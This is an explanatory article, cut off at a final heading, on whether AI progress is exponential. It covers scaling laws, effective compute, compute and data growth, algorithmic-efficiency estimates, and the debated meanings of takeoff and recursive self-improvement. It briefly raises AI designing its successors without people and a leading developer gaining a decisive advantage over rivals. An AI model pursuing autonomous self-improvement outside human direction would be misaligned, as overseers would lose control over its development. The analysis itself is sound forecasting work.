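# Is AI progress exponential, and would self-improving AI decide who reaches AGI first?

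## What do "exponential growth", "takeoff" and "recursive self-improvement" mean?

Progress in artificial intelligence (AI) is the growth in what AI systems can do and the fall in what they cost to build. Most of today's leading systems are large language models, neural networks that learn to predict text and are then trained further as assistants and as agents that carry out tasks. Over the past decade, developers have used more and more computing power to train such models and have found better ways to use it. The models now write code and run experiments for the companies that build them, so AI does part of the work of making better AI. Forecasters, economists and developers disagree about whether that will make progress speed up on its own, and how soon it might lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches skilled humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They also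 disagree about whether the leading developer would then pull away, perhaps as far as a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let it dominate all rivals.

This disagreement is partly about facts and partly about what words mean. "Exponential" in particular has both a loose sense (very fast) and an exact one, and people switch between the two.

### Shapes of growth

A quantity grows linearly if it gains the same amount every year, and exponentially if it gains the same percentage. Exponential growth therefore has a constant doubling time. A quantity that multiplies by *f* each year doubles every ln 2 / ln *f* years, so one that quadruples each year doubles every six months. Exponential growth can also be slow. Savings that earn 2% interest a year grow exponentially but take 35 years to double.

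In faster-than-exponential growth, the percentage growth rate rises, so the doubling time shrinks. Cunningham's survey *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) uses terms from the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, who separate growth that accelerates without limit but stays finite at every date from growth that reaches infinity in finite time. *The Singularity* (2010), by the philosopher David Chalmers, gives a version of the following example of the second kind. Suppose machines as able as people design computer chips, and double their own speed after two years. Running twice as fast, they need only one year for the next doubling, then six months, then three. The times add up to four years, even if the doublings continue forever. Chalmers grants that physics rules out the end of that series, though the early doublings remain possible.

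Growth can also follow an S-curve, which starts like an exponential, then slows and levels off as it approaches a ceiling. In the table, all four shapes start at 1, and the S-curve has a ceiling of 100.

| Year | Linear (adds 1 a year) | Exponential (doubles yearly) | Faster than exponential (×2, then ×3, ×4 …) | S-curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 3.9 |
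| 3 | 4 | 8 | 24 | 7.5 |
| 4 | 5 | 16 | 120 | 13.9 |
| 6 | 7 | 64 | 5,040 | 39 |
| 8 | 9 | 256 | 362,880 | 72 |

After three years the S-curve is still within 7% of the exponential, a gap that ordinary measurement error could hide. A good exponential fit to past data is therefore weak evidence about where the ceiling lies. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, concedes in its June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* that the exponential trends it charts may turn out to be S-curves. The company thinks this is unlikely because it has not yet seen the curve bend.

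The same progress can also look explosive on one scale and steady on another, because the logarithm of an exponential is a straight line. Chalmers observes that for any measure of intelligence that "explodes", there is almost certainly a rescaled measure, perhaps a logarithmic one, that does not. Claims of exponential growth are strongest when the unit is meaningful by itself, as dollars, hours and arithmetic operations are, and much weaker for test scores.

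### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's error to its compute, size and data. The error in question is usually the "loss", a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that loss falls as a power of the compute used in training, and that the relation holds over eight orders of magnitude:

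L = (C₀ / C)^0.05

Here L is the loss, C the compute and C₀ a constant. The exponent is so small that using ten times the compute only reduces the loss to 10^−0.05, or 89%, of its previous value. If compute grows fourfold a year, loss falls by about 7% a year, and halving the loss takes ten years and a millionfold increase in compute.

The claims that AI shows sharply diminishing returns and that it improves at a steady exponential rate may both be true. Each extra unit of compute reduces the loss by less than the one before. But developers have been multiplying their compute, and under a power law, multiplying compute by the same factor each year cuts the loss by the same percentage each year. If compute had instead grown each year by an amount equal to its starting level, the loss would have fallen by 3.4% in the first year and by less than 0.5% in the eleventh. Steady progress along a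 scaling law therefore needs exponentially growing inputs, and progress slows if the inputs stop multiplying, even though the law still holds.

Kaplan and colleagues fitted their formula to the whole loss, while noting that the trend must flatten before the loss reaches zero. Some of the error can never go away, because no model can know which of several reasonable words a writer happened to pick. At DeepMind, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, put that floor into the formula:

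L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

N is the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the network) and D is the number of training tokens. The 1.69 is the floor, and only the loss above it can be reduced. If compute is split optimally between model size and data, the fit implies that this reducible loss shrinks as compute to the power −0.15, so ten times the compute leaves about 70% of it. This is a faster decline than an exponent of 0.05 gives, partly because it applies only to the loss above the floor, but both are power laws.

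Both papers are now dated, and both describe only the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Textbook accounts such as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still begin with them and stress that doubling model or dataset size reduces the loss by only a few per cent. But ability does not change in proportion to loss. A small fall in loss can separate a model that fails at a task from one that manages it, so capability needs its own measures.

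### Effective compute

Hoffmann and colleagues also overturned earlier advice on how to use more compute. Given ten times the compute, Kaplan and colleagues would have made the model 5.5 times larger and the training data only 1.8 times larger. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models and concluded that both should grow equally, by about 3.2 times. Kaplan and colleagues had used one training schedule for runs of every length, which made short runs look worse than they were. To test their conclusion, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It used the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, and it beat Gopher across a wide range of tests.

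That gain came from knowing how to use the operations better, without a bigger computer. Researchers call this kind of improvement a gain in algorithmic efficiency. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability, so halving the compute needed doubles the efficiency. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If a developer uses four times as much compute as last year, with methods three times as efficient, its effective compute has grown twelvefold. On the exponent of Kaplan and colleagues, that would cut the loss by 12%, compared with 7% from the extra training compute alone.

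Effective compute is a simplification, because it assumes that a better method saves the same share of compute in a small model as in a large one. It is still useful for distinguishing between adding compute, which takes chips, buildings and electricity, and improving algorithms, which takes research that AI might do.

### Good's argument

The classic statement of where that could lead is *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by the mathematician I. J. Good. He imagined a machine that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". He expected such a machine by 2000.

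"Unquestionably" is too strong. Even if a machine can design a better one, we don't know how much better it would be or how long the design would take. The argument needs what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that gains in intelligence always bring proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligent systems. This thesis could be false. If a 10% gain in intelligence led to only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on, each machine would be more intelligent than the one that designed it, but the total gain would level off at about 21%.

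Good's argument also depends on how long each improvement takes. If each generation of machines is 10% better than the last and takes a year to design, growth is exponential at 10% a year, and there is no explosion. If each generation takes longer to design than the one before, growth is slower than exponential. Good therefore assumed that better designers always find the next improvements fast enough, which the definition of an ultraintelligent machine does not guarantee. Cunningham and colleagues make the same objection from economics. Ideas may become harder to find as the easy ones run out, and research may have to wait for some input that clever machines cannot supply. In their account, the outcome depends on whether a 1% improvement in algorithms raises the pace of further improvement by more than 1%.

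Chalmers still thinks the argument survives in a weaker form. The thesis only has to hold within one family of designs for perhaps a hundred steps, rather than for all possible machines or for ever, and it would be odd if human intelligence were near the upper limit. The argument also doesn't require intelligence to be a single thing. It requires some ability that machines can use to build machines with more of that ability, and Chalmers suggests programming. Other abilities would then rise only as far as they are correlated with that one, so an explosion in programming skill might also improve scientific reasoning but leave wisdom roughly where it was.

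### Takeoff

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. People disagree about its speed, and the labels "slow" and "fast" are misleading. In a 2018 test that Cunningham quotes, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano defined takeoff as "slow" if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year, and "fast" otherwise. Doubling in four years means growing about 19% a year. The economist Robin Hanson had estimated that the actual world economy doubles about every 15 years, which means growing under 5% a year, so Christiano's slow takeoff would mean growth at about four times that rate.

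Christiano measures takeoff by the economy, while others look only at AI. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, also in Cunningham's survey, describe a "software intelligence explosion" as several years of AI progress squeezed into one by better software alone. Cunningham and colleagues reserve "intelligence explosion" for the mathematical extreme in which capabilities go to infinity in finite time. The event Ho and Whitfill describe could happen in a laboratory while world output barely moved, so economists and AI researchers who give different odds of a fast takeoff may be forecasting different things. *Against the singularity hypothesis*, a philosophical critique, guards against this confusion by splitting the idea into a quantity, a claim that its growth accelerates, and a claim that the acceleration causes a break in human history, so that someone can accept the second part and still doubt the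 third.

### Recursive self-improvement

In its broadest sense, recursive self-improvement (RSI) means AI improving the process that makes the next AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, popularised the phrase, and he had in mind a "seed AI" built to understand and rewrite itself. Today, by contrast, a finished model helps a company's staff write the code and run the experiments that produce a different, later model. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), the sceptic Eryk Salvaggio asks what the "self" in the phrase is. The question is fair, because what improves is a company's whole research operation, including its people and computers.

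A note by researchers at METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, sorts current usage into three rival senses.

Under the loosest definition, recursive self-improvement (RSI) occurs whenever a model's abilities help people or machines make better models. The METR researchers find Elon Musk and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy using the term this way. The software developer Simon Willison similarly defines it on his weblog (2026) to include any AI system that helps train its successor. RSI in this sense already exists. The problem with this definition, as Cunningham and colleagues remark, is that almost any technology in history has contributed to its own improvement.

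A stricter definition of recursive self-improvement requires feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, uses this definition in *Lossy self-improvement*, published in Interconnects, where he accepts that AI is helping to improve AI but denies that a fast takeoff follows.

Anthropic's essay defines recursive self-improvement (RSI) as an AI system designing and developing its own successor without people. "We are not there yet", the company wrote in June 2026. A month earlier, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) had reported that Anthropic saw early signs of AI speeding up AI research, and had called that process recursive self-improvement. The two texts used different definitions, so the essay does not mean that Anthropic had backed down. Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder who wrote the essay with Marina Favaro, has since distinguished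 a "maximalist" RSI, which is autonomous, from a "prosaic" one, in which the productivity of AI companies compounds.

AI can become autonomous without progress accelerating, and progress can accelerate without AI becoming autonomous. Machines that design their successors with no human help meet Anthropic's definition even if the gains shrink from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and progress slows toward a halt. Alternatively, people might keep choosing every research question while AI does the rest of the work ever faster. Progress could then accelerate for years without any AI building its successor autonomously. There are also degrees of full autonomy. The forecaster Ajeya Cotra calls it "adequacy" when machines can barely keep a field going without people, and "supremacy" when removing the people would make the field more productive. A system that had only reached adequacy could build its own successor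 more slowly than a human team with AI tools would.

For these reasons, the METR researchers, two of whom worked on the paper by Cunningham and colleagues, no longer use RSI as a technical term. Instead, they ask how strong the feedback is and whether it could produce self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress keeps speeding up even if human labour, compute and all other outside inputs stop growing.

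## How fast have training compute and data grown, and how long can that last?

Those outside inputs are still growing fast. The compute used to train frontier language models, the most capable of their day, has grown about fivefold a year since 2020 (90% interval: four to six times), according to *Trends in AI*, which the research organisation Epoch AI last updated in November 2026. At that rate, training compute doubles every 5.2 months, and the largest runs now take roughly 10,000 times as many operations as those of 2020. Epoch AI also finds that training compute for AI models has grown nearly as fast since 2010, at 4.4 times a year.

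The fivefold growth rate is much better supported up to early 2025 than after it, because outsiders know little about the leading models released since then. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI used less compute for the final training run of GPT-5 than for that of the earlier GPT-4.5. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reports that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, though some may have taken more (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). The largest run that Epoch AI had identified, for xAI's 2025 model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶.

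### How outsiders estimate training compute

Training compute is easy to estimate when a developer publishes a model's size and the amount of training text. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so training Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens took about 6 × 10²³ operations.

Leading developers now rarely publish either number, so outsiders estimate compute from the hardware. They multiply the number of chips by their peak speed, the share of that speed the run achieves (its utilisation) and the length of the run. Meta, for example, trained its 2024 model Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips (Rahman, *AI training cluster sizes increased by more than 20x since 2016*). An H100 can perform at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second. A cluster of that size running for 60 days would perform about 3.4 × 10²⁵ operations at 40% utilisation,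 and half as many at 20%. Estimates in dollars are more uncertain because they also depend on the rental price of the chips. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, allow for utilisation of 15% to 35% in ordinary training and rental prices of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. Across those ranges, the estimated cost of the same run varies by a factor of almost five.

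The hardware method also shows where the growth in training compute came from. Epoch AI's median estimates are that, since 2018, the number of chips per run has grown by a factor of 1.69 a year, the length of runs by 1.53 and the speed of each chip by 1.41. Multiplied together, these give 3.6, somewhat below the 4.2 Epoch measured directly for the same period, because one of the three figures is missing for many models. More chips account for about 40% of the growth, longer runs for a third and faster chips for the rest.

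The cost of a frontier training run has grown 3.5-fold a year, and Epoch AI finds that AI chips' performance per dollar has risen 49% a year since 2023. Together, these rates imply that compute grows 5.2-fold a year, which is close to the measured rate. On a logarithmic scale, higher spending therefore accounts for about three quarters of the growth, and cheaper computing for the rest.

Longer training runs will soon stop adding to compute growth. A run that lasts too long is outperformed by one that starts later with better chips and methods, and Epoch AI puts the economic limit at about nine months. On current trends, frontier runs will reach that limit around 2027. Run length has grown 1.4 times a year since 2020, so if it stopped growing, the fivefold annual growth in training compute would fall to about 3.6-fold, unless developers added chips faster to compensate.

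### One training run and a whole company

A company's total compute is far larger than any one training run uses. OpenAI has disclosed that the data centres it uses had an electrical capacity of 0.2 gigawatts (GW) at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that the 2025 capacity provides the computing power of about 1.7 million H100s, 17 times the total two years earlier. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reaches a broadly similar answer through an independent check, dividing OpenAI's reported $16 billion cloud bill for 2025 by plausible rental prices. Estimates are rougher for developers inside larger companies, such as Google DeepMind, for which the 90% interval runs from 1.0 to 2.5 million H100-equivalents.

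This compute serves users as well as research. In 2024 OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development (R&D), and Epoch AI cites reports of $1.8 billion for inference (running finished models for users). By 2025 the two shares were roughly equal.

Even within R&D, the final training runs of released models account for only a small share of spending. Denain and Wu estimate that share at about 10% for OpenAI in 2024 and, using the stock-market filings of two Chinese developers, at 12% for Z.ai and 23% for MiniMax. Most of the rest went on experiments, generating training data and models that the companies never released. Experiments often leave chips idle, so the final runs' share of computing operations is probably higher than their share of spending.

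This explains how GPT-5 could have a smaller final training run than its predecessor while OpenAI's R&D compute spending rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. Total R&D compute is the better measure for judging the pace of progress, because a developer's final run can shrink without its total compute use falling.

### Data

Datasets have grown more slowly than compute. Under Hoffmann and colleagues' rule, each fivefold rise in compute should come with about 2.2 times as much text, and the actual pace has been close to that. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens in 2020, and the Chinese company Alibaba trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion in 2025, which is growth by a factor of about 2.6 a year.

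The supply of human text grows far more slowly. Pablo Villalobos and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the usable stock of public text was about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They expected developers to use all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032. A rough calculation gives a date in the same range. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, a run on 300 trillion tokens would need a model of 15 trillion parameters and 2.7 × 10²⁸ operations, about 54 times as many as Grok 4 took. If training compute grew fivefold each year, runs would reach that size two and a half years after Grok 4, around the start of 2028.

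Developers can get around this limit by training on synthetic data, meaning text that models have written. They can also use reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can check. The model attempts a problem many times, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. One mathematics problem can supply thousands of attempts without any new human text.

Both methods replace text with compute. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario published in 2025, projects that a leading company will use 20% of its compute on synthetic data in 2027. Reinforcement learning also uses chips less efficiently, because the model spends much of the run generating attempts. Denain and Wu assume utilisation of only 5% to 20%. Tasks that a program can mark then become the scarce input. Software and mathematics have plenty of them, but nobody has a quick automatic test of whether a research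 question was worth asking. Developers therefore seem able to make up for the exhaustion of human text with more compute in some fields, but it looks like a more serious limit in others.

### Power, chips and money

Epoch AI's published growth rates, including those in *AI scaling*, show that frontier developers have been growing faster than the industries that supply them.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time |
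|---|---|---|
| Compute in one frontier training run | 5× | 5 months |
| OpenAI's total compute, 2023–2025 | 4× | 6 months |
| Cost of one frontier training run | 3.5× | 7 months |
| Capacity of the largest data centre | 3.3× | 7 months |
| Computing power of AI chips sold | 2.5× | 9 months |
| Capital spending of the largest cloud companies | 1.7× | 16 months |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.5× | 21 months |

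Chip sales can grow 2.5-fold a year because spending grows 1.7-fold and each dollar buys 1.5 times as much compute. OpenAI and Anthropic have outpaced this supply by taking a larger share of it. Together they used perhaps 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI shows that if the two companies start with 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world total triples, their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. After that, they can hardly grow faster than the world total.

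Even if growth in the world's total compute sped up to fourfold a year, that pace could not last long unless AI itself transformed the economy. AI capital spending is already approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output, and takes most of the operating profits of the cloud companies that spend the most. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects that the largest of these companies will spend $770 billion in 2026 and more than $1 trillion in 2027. If chips keep improving at their present rate, quadrupling the world's compute every year would require spending to grow 2.7-fold a year. After four years, spending would have risen from 1% to about half of today's world output. Even at its present growth rate of 70% a year, it would reach 8%. Because world output would also grow, the actual shares would be slightly lower.

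Revenue gives investors a reason to keep paying. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, twelve times that of a year earlier. The company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure that quarter, and Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that this spending is growing about fourfold a year. But quarterly revenue growth fell from 144% to 47%, and the company went from an operating profit to an operating loss of $567 million. Anthropic attributed the loss mainly to the high price of computers rented at short notice and a $2 billion charge for matching donations, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Anthropic has also signed commitments of about $895 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure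 over the next two decades. That is 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate, so the company is relying on much more growth. OpenAI was further from covering its costs in 2025, when it spent $34 billion against revenue of $13 billion, according to *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026).

Even with enough money, companies need about two years to build a gigawatt-scale data centre, so they must already be planning or building most of the very large sites that will open in 2028. The largest known site, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s. Meta expects its Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million by January 2028, but if the computing power of the largest site kept doubling every seven months, it would be about 6 million by then. OpenAI forecasts that its electrical capacity will be in the "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. If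 that means 12 GW, its capacity will grow about 2.5-fold a year, down from threefold.

High-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins memory to processors, limited chip output in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Factories had enough processors. Demand still exceeded supply in early 2026, when the hourly price of renting a chip rose by about 30%.

These limits suggest that growth will slow in the late 2020s but not stop suddenly. Even if capital spending stayed flat, companies would keep adding chips each year, and each year's chips would be better.

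### What a compute slowdown would do

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how much a slowdown in compute growth would delay AI progress. It measures progress by METR's time horizon, which is how long a task takes skilled humans if a model can complete it with a 50% success rate. The time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

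In their model, the time horizon depends on effective compute, and algorithmic efficiency, A, improves according to

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

where E is the compute that developers use for experiments. The exponent λ sets how much extra experiments help, and β how quickly ideas become harder to find. The formula has no term for researchers. If compute keeps growing steadily, algorithmic efficiency settles into growing λ/β times as fast as E. Assuming that training and experiment compute grow together, this gives

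growth of time horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of R&D compute

where γ is the percentage gain in time horizon from 1% more training compute, and "growth" means the logarithm of the yearly factor. Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.45 and take a value of 0.95 for λ/β, so the time horizon should grow about 0.9 times as fast as compute. In OpenAI's record from 2018 to 2025, the two grew at nearly the same rate.

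Under this proportionality, if compute growth fell from fourfold a year to the 2.5-fold rate of chip sales, a seven-month doubling time would stretch to between ten and eleven months, because the logarithm of compute growth would fall by a third. Whitfill and colleagues instead used OpenAI's own spending projections, as reported in September 2025, under which compute growth slows from about 2028. They forecast that AI will complete month-long tasks half the time in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continues. At 80% reliability, the same milestone comes seven years later than on the old trend. More distant milestones are delayed longer because more of the doublings they need happen after the slowdown begins.

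A comparison of different-sized models within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, tested the link between compute and time horizon. Models in each family share the same algorithms. On logarithmic scales, the relationship was nearly a straight line over about four orders of magnitude of compute, though it flattened somewhat at the highest levels of compute. If that flattening is real, the projected delay for week-long tasks is seven years instead of two. Because the comparison holds algorithms fixed, it can't test the assumption that compute drives algorithmic progress. The long-run trends can't test it either, because OpenAI's compute and staff were both growing, and either could have caused the steady rise in the time horizon.

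Epoch AI finds that growth in the time horizon sped up by 40% around October 2024, as reasoning models and reinforcement learning spread. Growth in OpenAI's R&D compute did not speed up to match. Its spending on that compute rose 1.8-fold from 2024 to 2025, and even if each dollar bought twice as much computing as the year before, compute grew 3.6-fold, close to the past trend of about 3.3-fold. A better method seems to have sped up progress without a matching rise in compute growth. One episode and rough spending figures cannot refute the model, especially as the new method may itself have come out of earlier experiments, but they are evidence against strict proportionality between progress and compute growth.

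The forecast's timing is also out of date. OpenAI told investors in February 2026 to expect about $600 billion in compute spending, but by July its projection had risen to $856 billion (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). If the extra money makes compute grow faster after 2028, the delays will be shorter.

Whitfill and colleagues also tried adding human researchers to the model. Halving compute growth then cuts growth in the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. However, that calculation assumes OpenAI's staff keeps growing 1.6-fold a year. AI systems that do research could add labour much faster, and Whitfill and colleagues state that their main model rules out an acceleration driven by software alone. The delays they project therefore apply only while experiments, rather than researchers, limit the search for better algorithms.

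## How much of the progress comes from better algorithms?

Researchers can estimate compute use from chip orders and electricity bills. No such records exist for algorithmic efficiency, so they infer it from how much more models have improved than they would have with extra compute alone.

The method is easiest to follow with round numbers. Suppose a developer trains models of several sizes with the same methods and data. The one that takes 10²⁴ operations scores 50 on some test and the one that takes 10²⁵ scores 60, so ten times the compute is worth 10 points. A year later, the developer spends 10²⁵ operations on a new model, which scores 65. Last year's methods would have needed about 3.2 × 10²⁵ operations to reach that score, because 5 points are worth half a power of ten. Algorithmic efficiency has therefore grown 3.2-fold in a year. In symbols:

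score = k × ln F + b

yearly gain in efficiency = e^(Δb / k)

F is training compute, k is how much extra compute helps, b is the quality of the methods, and Δb is the rise in b over a year. The weak point is k, because halving it squares the estimated efficiency gain. If ten times the compute had added only 5 points, the same 5-point improvement would have implied a tenfold gain in efficiency.

### Why the estimates differ so much

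For years the standard estimate was a threefold gain in efficiency a year, from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). They compared how well 231 models from 2012 to 2023 predicted three standard collections of text. They estimated the effects of compute and date together, using the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues but making each parameter and training token count for more every year, as though the model and its dataset were growing. If effective parameters grow at a rate g₁ and effective tokens at g₂, efficiency grows at g₁ + g₂, because compute is proportional to parameters times tokens. On this fit, the compute needed for a given loss halved about every eight months, which compounds to a 22,000-fold reduction from 2014 to 2023. Compute grew about a millionfold over the same period, so it contributed more than algorithms did.

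That estimate stops in 2023 and covers only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses benchmark scores, which also reflect reinforcement learning and other later training. It puts the scores on a single scale, the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and estimates k from three families of Meta's Llama models. The compute needed for a given score fell about sixfold a year. The central estimate rises to ninefold when the paper tracks the models with the best methods at each date instead of those with the best scores.

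Most of the uncertainty comes from k. The first two Llama families imply yearly gains of five times and four times, but Llama 3.1 implies twenty times, because extra compute seems to have helped the Llama 3.1 models less. Ho, Denain and colleagues could not explain the difference. They were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure but had no strong reason to exclude it.

Estimates are much higher when they measure how fast the compute needed to match a score falls after some model has first reached it. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the AI safety institute MIRI, draws a line for each score through the models that reached it with the least compute up to that point. The compute needed falls 16-fold a year on the median line and about 60-fold a year on a weighted average. The paper's forecast for the following year was a 20-fold fall, with an 80% interval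 from 2 to 200.

Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3 inflate the average gain, but the result holds without them. Many researchers think Meta and xAI made up for inefficient methods with enormous compute when they trained these models. If such a model is the first to reach a score, almost any careful successor will look much more efficient. A rerun without the two models lowered the average to 44-fold and left the median at 16-fold. The instability of the estimates is harder to dismiss, since the calculated gain for individual scores runs from about twofold to 30,000-fold a year.

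Catching up is also easier than leading. A follower can train a small model on a larger model's answers, which is called distillation, or tune its model to the tests. It can also train with less compute by having the model reason at length about each answer, which takes more compute when the model is used. The catch-up rate is therefore probably higher than the rate at which better methods advance the frontier.

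The low-end estimate comes from experiments in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026). Patel and Han combined publicly known training recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public datasets from the same years, trained models on the combinations with up to 10¹⁹ operations, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over the six years, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. The yearly figure in the table assumes that these two gains multiply.

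| Source | What it compares | Period | Efficiency gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Loss on standard texts | 2012–2023 | 2.8× (90% interval 1.5–64×) |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Benchmark scores of frontier models | to November 2025 | 6× (range 1–50×) |
| MIRI | Least compute that reaches a given score | 2023–2025 | 16–60× |
| Patel and Han | Benchmark scores of small models | 2019–2025 | 1.9× |

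Much of what researchers call algorithmic progress is thus progress in finding, cleaning and writing data. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) gives a similar split for nanochat, a small model by Andrej Karpathy that matches OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 at about a six-hundredth of the training cost. The paper's rough guess is that better data cut the cost by a factor of 8, cheaper hardware by 6, better learning algorithms by 5, and code that makes better use of the chips by 2.5.

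### Gains that grow with scale

The fits behind the threefold and sixfold figures assume that a better method saves the same share of compute at every scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found that this assumption is wrong for the most important improvements. They also measured how much compute individual innovations saved in small models. The total savings were modest, and a handful of innovations accounted for most of them. Mixture of experts, a design in which each token passes through only part of the network, roughly halved the compute needed. Five other well-known refinements, including a better way to encode the positions of words, together improved efficiency less than 1.5-fold.

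Most of the remaining gain came from two changes whose value depends on scale. Around 2017, transformers, which process all the words of a text in parallel, began to replace LSTMs, networks that read one word at a time. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues corrected the balance between model size and training data.

Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes, and the transformer's advantage widened as compute grew. A difference in scaling exponents has this effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that loss is proportional to compute to the power −0.04 for the old design and −0.05 for the new one, and that the two reach the same loss at some small amount of compute. When the new design is trained with 10,000 times that amount, the old design needs ten times as much compute as the new one to match its loss. At 100 million times, it needs a hundred times as much.

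The correction by Hoffmann and colleagues also mattered more as models grew. A developer who followed the earlier advice while scaling up compute tenfold would have made the model too large, but by less than a factor of two. After a 10,000-fold increase, the model would have grown about 900-fold and the dataset only tenfold, when both should have grown a hundredfold.

Measured efficiency can therefore keep rising after people stop inventing better algorithms. With the made-up exponents above and compute growing fivefold a year, the transformer's advantage would grow by 50% a year without any new ideas. That may be why *Algorithmic progress in language models* found no clear slowdown after 2018, although the switch to transformers was well under way by then. It estimated that the transformer itself contributed only a factor of seven, and warned that scale dependence made the 22,000-fold total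 unreliable. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, by a self-described non-expert, estimates that all other improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018 total less than tenfold, or about 30% a year.

### What small experiments miss

Small-scale tests can mislead because an algorithm's benefit can depend on scale. A tokenizer or training setting that helps a small model may not help a large one, and an idea that barely helps a small model may help a large one a great deal. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example in which mixture of experts improves efficiency 1.1-fold at 10²⁰ operations and fourfold at 10²⁵. A laboratory that tested ideas only at the smaller scale might discard mixture of experts.

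Researchers can test an idea at several sizes and extrapolate to see whether it will work at scale, but the compute required grows quickly. The compute for one 10²⁶-operation run is enough for a million experiments at 10²⁰ operations but only a hundred at 10²⁴. AI systems that produced ideas faster than people do would still need this compute to test them, at least for ideas whose value appears only at scale. Small experiments may also understate past progress. Patel and Han found a 3.7-fold gain from better recipes at a ten-millionth of the compute of a 10²⁶-operation run, and the same recipes may save more at the frontier.

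Conversely, past estimates may overstate what research could achieve if compute stopped growing. In another of Davidson's examples, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ operations one year and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ the next. If the old methods would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the new model, efficiency seems to have grown 3.3-fold. But if the company had used only 10²⁵ operations with the new methods, the old methods might have needed 2.5 × 10²⁵ to match the result, a 2.5-fold gain.

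Davidson thinks the distortion is small in practice because companies probably compare their methods every few months, and compute grows little in between. This is a plausible guess about what companies do internally. The argument does not apply to estimates that span a decade in which compute grew a millionfold.

### Anthropic's account from the inside

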